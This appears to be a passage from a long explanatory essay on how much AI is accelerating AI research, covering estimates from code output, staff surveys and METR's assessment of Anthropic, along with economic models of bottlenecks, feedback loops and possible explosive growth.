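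The comparison is between two AIs, so nobody had to be persuaded to work without one. If Opus 4.6 helps at all on this task, Fable 5's uplift over working unaided must be more than 1.8. But making a program run faster is close to an ideal job for AI, because the participant can measure every attempt. The same people might have gained much less if they had needed to decide which program was worth writing.

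### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa tried to estimate without a trial how much AI was speeding up researchers inside a laboratory. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this implied.

He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI sped up only their coding. In the simplest economic model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code therefore gives an uplift of √8 = 2.83. By Greenblatt's rule, that speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77.

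The choice of elasticity might seem decisive, but Kwa found that it hardly matters here. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers who code faster soon run short of everything else and move their time there. They can then have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding enormously faster. If the two kinds of work are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed is enough. Kwa's results for different elasticities are:

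| σ between coding and other work | Implied gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The two effects nearly cancel because 8 is close to e² (about 7.39), where a small change in σ makes no difference. Kwa also used the table to argue that σ is probably at least 0.5, since he found it implausible that Anthropic's researchers coded more than 23 times as fast or spent less than 17% of their time coding. The eightfold increase in code also rules out a strict bottleneck, under which the amount of code could at most have doubled.

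The assumption about how much of a researcher's time coding used to take matters much more. If it took 30%, the simple model gives an uplift of 8^0.3 = 1.87 and a speed-up of 1.41. If it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3 and the speed-up 2.2. Kwa assumed that it took half because that was roughly the middle of what his acquaintances thought reasonable, and he said he was very unsure of it.

Kwa also recognised that lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI may help more with less important code, such as a quick script, than with code that an expensive training run depends on. When he allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

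AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and gives an estimated uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubted that wordiness explained much more than this. Code per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, but AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise, and he had not heard that the newer models were much wordier.

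Much of the new code may be for low-value tasks. Kwa's colleagues at METR used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depended on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method as a single check. People may simply enjoy making such things. A reader of Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where a team could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

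After allowing for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents. He thought the true figure could be higher, because he had assumed that AI helped only with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple calculation would give 3.2 instead of 2.83.

Others at METR disagreed with Kwa. Nate Rush found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much based on a single measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. The square root of 2.5 is 1.6, which would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.3.

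### What staff report

Surveys of Anthropic's staff give higher figures than Kwa's. In March 2026 the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output fourfold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports of about a twelvefold increase by November, when staff were using the company's unreleased models. METR's survey of a broader group of engineers and researchers found a roughly twofold uplift.

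Honest answers to such questions can still mislead, so METR (2026) asked its respondents separately about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would take without AI, and about value to them, their team or their managers. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make 20 charts in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. The gain in speed is about 16-fold, but if she would otherwise have made only one chart, the gain in value is much smaller.

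In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) thought the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but for other reasons. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

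The company's own assessment, published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. The company added that AI had sped up engineering work more than research judgement. Hall made roughly the same distinction between writing programs and designing the concepts behind them.

The company's statement is compatible with the survey a month earlier, in which staff reported fourfold output, even without any discount for exaggeration. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold uplift should speed up research by a factor of 2.14. But AI also progresses because companies train larger models, and that part does not speed up just because researchers do. If better methods and larger training runs each supplied half of the earlier progress, a 2.14-fold speed-up in methods would speed up total progress by a factor of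 (2.14 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.57.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these methods directly measures whether AI is improving faster. METR tried to do so in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR was not paid, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

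The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In effect, the growth rate, which Hall held constant for ten years, nearly doubled.

Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

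The estimate also depends on unreleased models, and adding the latest of them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make a lasting increase more plausible.

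METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because the tests mostly have clear answers. Many are also close to saturation, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and further progress hardly shows.

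Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, but it leaves the strongest evidence for the acceleration secret. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

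A smaller difficulty was that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Another was that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with a large margin for error, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

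Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although they saw "signs of life".

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used the doubled pace of AI progress to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods. If methods and larger training runs used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double, from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI, Cotra estimated that AI speeds up researchers by a factor of between two and three.

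She then assumed that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or between four and nine. She raised this to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. An uplift of ten would be like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passed, and she doubted that any amount of hiring could have matched that.

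The table applies Greenblatt's rule to the uplift figures. The last column assumes that methods and larger training runs contributed equally to past progress, and that discoveries don't get harder to find.

| Basis of the estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with Rush's discounts | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
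| Code, taken at face value | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Cotra's estimate, November 2026 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The figures cover different periods. Kwa's data end in the second quarter of 2026, and staff had better models by November. But a rise from 2.5 to 10 within a few months would be remarkable, so either uplift rose very quickly, Kwa's method misses much of what AI does, or something other than labour explains part of the acceleration.

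Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that much of the speedup came from giving researchers more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but researchers also need compute to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion. After accounting for this increase, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

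A rough calculation shows why. If labour and research computing grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms under Greenblatt's rule, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Whether the rest should count as AI's contribution depends on the question. If a company buys more chips because AI has made its researchers more productive, the purchase is part of the same feedback loop. But the company could not repeat the gain with a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli's lower share is the right one for an explosion driven only by software.

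Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if labour alone roughly doubled the pace of research, computing cannot be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe. This assumes that the computing power used for research did not also start growing faster. Tadepalli suspects that it did, in which case the doubling is weak evidence of what more labour could achieve without faster growth in computing.

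Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Shortages of computing power could still start to limit progress later, when labour has grown much further. He says progress would become two to three times faster after full automation even if it never accelerated beyond that.

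### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects its models improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

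Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR also saw a confidential version that was less definite. That version called a speedup factor above 2 plausible, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

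Early in November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and on 10 November it said that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold, though the company was unsure. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It is weaker evidence than METR's measurement that a doubling has already happened, although Anthropic has much better access to the data.

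The threshold excludes gains from more computing. Kwa calculated that if a laboratory's computing grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast (8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55). Only a factor of two would come from AI, so the laboratory would only just reach the threshold.

### Research judgement

If AI speeds up engineering most, choosing what to try becomes the slow part of research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Leading research takes judgement as well as engineering, so the forecast holds only if AI gets better at both.

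Better judgement would ease the shortage of chips as well as the shortage of researchers. If an AI needed only half as many experiments as a person to reach the same result, the laboratory would in effect have twice as much computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make research a further 2^0.45 = 1.37 times faster.

Judgement may also be harder to learn than engineering. A researcher who can run a short experiment and change course soon finds out whether the idea was good. Someone judging a proposal for a long project gets no such feedback and has to imagine how months of work would turn out.

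Research judgement is also harder to test. An examiner can compare an AI's choices between proposals with those of experts, but the experts may be wrong. A model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, and only carrying out both projects would show who chose better.

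## Dependence on chips, capital and the rest of the economy

Better judgement would help a laboratory get more out of its chips, but other companies still have to make them. A laboratory also needs electricity, and it pays for both with money from customers and investors. Hall took all this for granted. The last of his seven assumptions was that outside chip-makers would keep cutting prices at the usual pace and could supply as much computing as his copies could buy with their salaries.

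The copies in his scenario would have needed little money. Their budget is 30,000 salaries of $100,000, or $3 billion a year, and it never grows. Real laboratories rely on budgets that grow very fast, but no industry can indefinitely grow faster than the economy that supplies it.

### A growing share of the economy

In *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that a shortage of human programmers is the main obstacle to better machines. Even if it were, he argues, a million times as many programmers would soon run short of something else, such as chips or energy. Getting more of those means advancing the whole economy, which nearly everyone is working on already. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

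Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel already improves itself by using its latest chips to design the next ones, but this never led to runaway growth. Google didn't have runaway growth either. When Naam wrote in 2010, the percentage growth rates of its revenue, staff and number of servers were all falling. The Intel example is weaker than it looks, because Intel's engineers only use its chips, whereas an AI would run on them.

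Vinding's conclusion also omits a stage in which an industry that starts small can grow faster than the economy for years by taking a larger share of it, as AI is doing now. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If computing power per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, buyers must be spending about 1.9 times as much each year (2.5 ÷ 1.3).

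Four of the largest buyers, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, invested about $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. That is about a third of 1% of world output. If AI investment started from that share and grew 1.9-fold a year while world output grew by 3%, it would reach a tenth of world output after five and a half years and all of it after a little over nine. Growth in AI investment would have to slow well before then.

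Once AI's share of the economy stopped rising, its budget could grow only as fast as the economy. Computing power would then grow at about 0.29 a year (0.03 from economic growth plus 0.26 from better chips), or 1.3-fold, instead of 2.5-fold. In the standard model with returns to research of r = 0.5, this would cut the long-run growth of the AI workforce from about sixfold a year to 1.8-fold. So the wider economy limits AI, but at present rates the limit is several years away, and by then AI might have changed how fast the economy grows or chips improve.

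### Would money be found?

Sandberg once asked a futurist mailing list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He offered seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, the need for experiments, software complexity, hardware supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore and his colleague Ben Goertzel replied in their essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that none of these was likely to be a serious obstacle.

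Loosemore and Goertzel argued that economic growth and the investment climate would quickly become irrelevant, because an AI able to understand and improve its own design would attract heavy investment whatever the state of the economy. Japan's economy was stagnant at the time, but they had no doubt that its government and companies would pay to develop such a machine. Rival governments would do all they could to build it first, and might turn whole economies over to the task, as in the Apollo programme. The AI would also be useful at once in software, finance and defence, and the profits from that work would pay for more research.

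In 2011 they acknowledged that investment in general AI was noticeably weak, but correctly predicted that this would change. It changed well before anyone had built the machine they described. The $400 billion that four companies invested in 2025 equals more than 1% of American output, a larger share than NASA's budget reached at its Apollo-era peak in 1966.

Investors can move money into AI from other uses, but once there is little left to move, economic growth matters a great deal. They also can't buy more chips than factories can make. Loosemore and Goertzel conceded that if the first such AI needed a supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of those machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

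They also set a low bar, since they were willing to call it "an explosion of sorts" if machines took a century to become 1,000 times as intelligent as people. An economy growing at its present pace could probably support that.

### Growth modes

Vinding grants that the world economy has sped up suddenly before and might do so again, but he thinks recent trends in economic and hardware growth give reason to doubt it. Hanson made the best-known case that it will speed up again. In IEEE Spectrum, he divided the human past into three eras, each with a roughly steady doubling time. The last column counts the doublings up to the time he wrote.

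| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold | 10 |

Hanson wrote that if the next jump were as large as the last two, the economy would soon double within a week to a month. His figures give a slower pace of about three weeks to three months, which is a 15-year doubling time divided by 250 and by 60. Even at three months per doubling, the economy would grow 16-fold in a year.

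Hanson thought only machines that could replace human labour could cause such a jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each too small a part of a rich economy, but wages make up about two-thirds of its income, so replacing labour would affect almost everything. He gave three reasons to expect faster growth. Factories can make machines much faster than parents and schools can produce workers, and he thought this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would devote more resources to improving computers. His forecast doesn't require machines to become cleverer than people, or recursive self-improvement by any single AI or company.

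Hall built on these figures in the second of his Foresight Institute essays. He proposed to measure the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy, because smarter people and machines matter only if they get more done. He found another 60-fold jump hard to believe. If each era lasted about as many doublings as the one before, but the economy doubled 60 times as fast, each era would be a sixtieth as long as the last, and infinitely many would fit into a finite time. To avoid this, he assumed the jumps shrink by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15. A 15-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one, which is close to the pace of Moore's law.

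Hall thought each jump in economic growth begins with a change in how people handle information, and that the physical economy catches up later. Printing and science came before the Industrial Revolution. The number of scientific papers had doubled every 15 years since the 1700s, long before the economy grew that fast. Hall thought computers and the internet, with doubling times of about a year, might be early signs of the next era in the same way. He expected the shift to take about a decade and to happen between the 2020s and the 2040s.

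Hall argues that the economy grows as information technology improves, rather than holding it back. The evidence for this is thin, and he called part of the argument "a shot in the dark". He had two jumps to work with and chose a rule that fitted both. Writing appeared thousands of years after farming, so he had to count cave pictures and tally marks as information technology to make agriculture fit the rule.

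Hanson's longer jumps rest on the same two cases, and nobody measured output or population for most of the period. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built a detailed statistical model of long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that we might learn no more from advanced mathematics than from verbal argument. The history shows that the world economy's growth rate can change, but we can't infer much from it about the size or date of another change.

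### Three feedback loops

AI progress doesn't depend equally on every part of the economy. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the first, AI develops better software. In the second, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories.

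| Loop | Work that AI has to take over | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip-makers and their equipment suppliers | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
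| Chip production | All the labour of building and running factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10^5 |

The paper describes these figures as very rough. The probabilities exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, and the gains are estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching a physical limit. The last of these estimates assumes that chips use only energy captured on Earth.

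The software loop can run without any growth in the wider economy, because it uses chips that already exist. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research and on how many experiments a fixed stock of chips allows. If the loop does accelerate, Vinding's argument fails for as long as the acceleration lasts. Software could then improve by a factor of thousands while the supply of chips and electricity hardly changed.

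Improving chip technology requires a little more outside help. Existing factories can make chips of a new design, sometimes within weeks, so this loop doesn't need more factories, but it does need the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment-maker ASML. Replacing the old chips also takes time. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as they had ever made before.

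Only the chip production loop needs general economic growth, and in a sense it is general economic growth, because it includes mines, construction, transport and power stations as well as factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think this loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. If the robots also find any way to improve their own design, doubling their number more than doubles what they produce. This reasoning leaves out shortages of raw materials, although in the past new methods have more than made up for them.

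So the loop that needs least from the economy is also the most likely to stall, and the most powerful loop has the longest delays. In one of the paper's scenarios, software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst, then stalls until better chips and new factories arrive. Vinding's view would hold only after the burst. In another scenario, the first two loops are too weak to accelerate progress, which starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up only as industry expands.

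The paper also suggests that a doubling time of days is conceivable for chip production, because fruit flies multiply that fast. A pair can in principle become about 200 adults in eight days, and every new fly has a brain, which is a kind of computer. But flies keep up that pace only while they have enough fruit, which they don't produce themselves. A factory that copied itself every few days would need mines and power stations that grew at the same pace.

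### When the loops reinforce one another

Three feedback loops can together produce explosive growth, meaning growth faster than exponential, even if each is too weak to do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combines them in a model of the whole economy. In the model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, so better software helps to design chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

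Several feedbacks can together make growth accelerate even if none of them could do so alone. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% more AI research labour eventually makes software 0.7% better. Better software means more research labour from the same chips, so the next round adds 0.49%, the one after that 0.34%, and so on. Because the rounds shrink, the total increase never exceeds about 3.3%. Now suppose that the same 1% also makes chips 0.2% better and raises output enough to pay for 0.2% more of them. Each 1% then leads to another 1.1%, so every round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates without limit. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money: growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

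In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that full automation of software research, together with just 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means only that the equations reach infinity. The important result is that the rest of the economy needed so little automation. The six-year figure depends on how the researchers interpret current trends, and any such interpretation relies on estimates of software progress, which differ widely.

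They add that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Economists who study bottlenecks mostly agree that this would be true if automation were that fast, but many expect it to be much slower.

### Weak links

Bottlenecks matter more as everything else improves. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, base their argument on an effect the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Farming and manufacturing have become far more productive, yet their share of GDP has fallen, while slowly improving services have taken a larger share. Food became so cheap that people now spend most of their money on other things. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

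Suppose an economy consists of two equally important kinds of work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. AI doubles the output of the first kind every year, and the second doesn't improve.

| Year | Output of the automated work | Total output | Growth during the year | Automated work's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
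| 2 | 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.94 | 3% | 3% |

The automated work keeps improving at the same rate, but it gets so cheap that after five years nearly all spending goes to the work that AI can't do. Further improvement adds less and less to total output, which can never exceed 2.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the American economy. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by

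(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. If machines did a third of all work with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 19% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. It would rise by 50% at σ = 0.5 and more than triple at σ = 0.75. The result is therefore very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured for such large changes.

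The formula holds the set of automated tasks fixed, but historically most growth came from enlarging that set. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had never used machines for any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines improved at their work faster than people did, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across the private sector, and businesses gained by moving more tasks to them.

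Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The direction of the finding is believable, but the numbers are unreliable.

They then simulated a future in which AI automates research as well as ordinary work. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income in this faster case becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but this does not happen if even 3% of tasks are essential and always need people.

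Both simulations accelerate, as does the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The gap between six years and more than thirty comes mainly from how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor discusses a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and growth to reach at least 30% by then. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

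Computing gives economists a strong historical example, because American growth stayed at about 2% a year while computers improved enormously. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that somebody told in 1970 about the coming fall in computing prices might well have predicted that most workers would become obsolete.

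The example is less decisive for AI that can choose the matrix. Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only after AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

Slow growth in the economy would not by itself stop recursive self-improvement. Unlimited software may be worth only 2% of GDP, but software is a much larger part of AI research, so that research could speed up a great deal while the rest of the economy hardly changed. Research has its own weak links, such as experiments and judgement, but they differ from those that hold back hospitals and building sites.

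However, an economy full of weak links would reduce the economic feedback in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. If much better AI adds little to total output, it creates little new money for chips. Laboratories would then have to keep taking a larger share of existing spending, which they could do for less than a decade at recent rates.

### Output, productivity and organisational change

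American statistics for the third quarter of 2026 show a large investment boom but no explosion in growth. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The upward revision to that figure reflected business investment in AI and consumer spending. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

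The second figure better reflects what AI has done for the economy so far. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, even if it never makes anyone more productive. But one quarter's figures can't show which theory is right, because Hall expected the physical economy to follow information technology after a delay, and the weak-link models also predict years of modest growth before any acceleration.

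Slow adoption is another possible reason for the delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November to study what stands between AI's abilities and its effects on society. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI itself. They reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove these obstacles. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

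This claim is about AI's effects on society, and AI laboratories don't face many of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. A hospital must satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before using a new model, while a laboratory's programmers can start using one before the public has heard of it. Anthropic's staff handed most of their coding to AI in little more than a year. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that more evidence is needed on the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

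Organisational change still affects laboratories indirectly. Customers who are slow to reorganise their work will buy less AI, which leaves less money for the next generation of chips. Electricity companies, planning authorities and chip-makers also have to change how they work before a laboratory can get much more computing power. A laboratory can replace its best model in a few months without their cooperation, but new power stations and chip factories take longer and depend on it.
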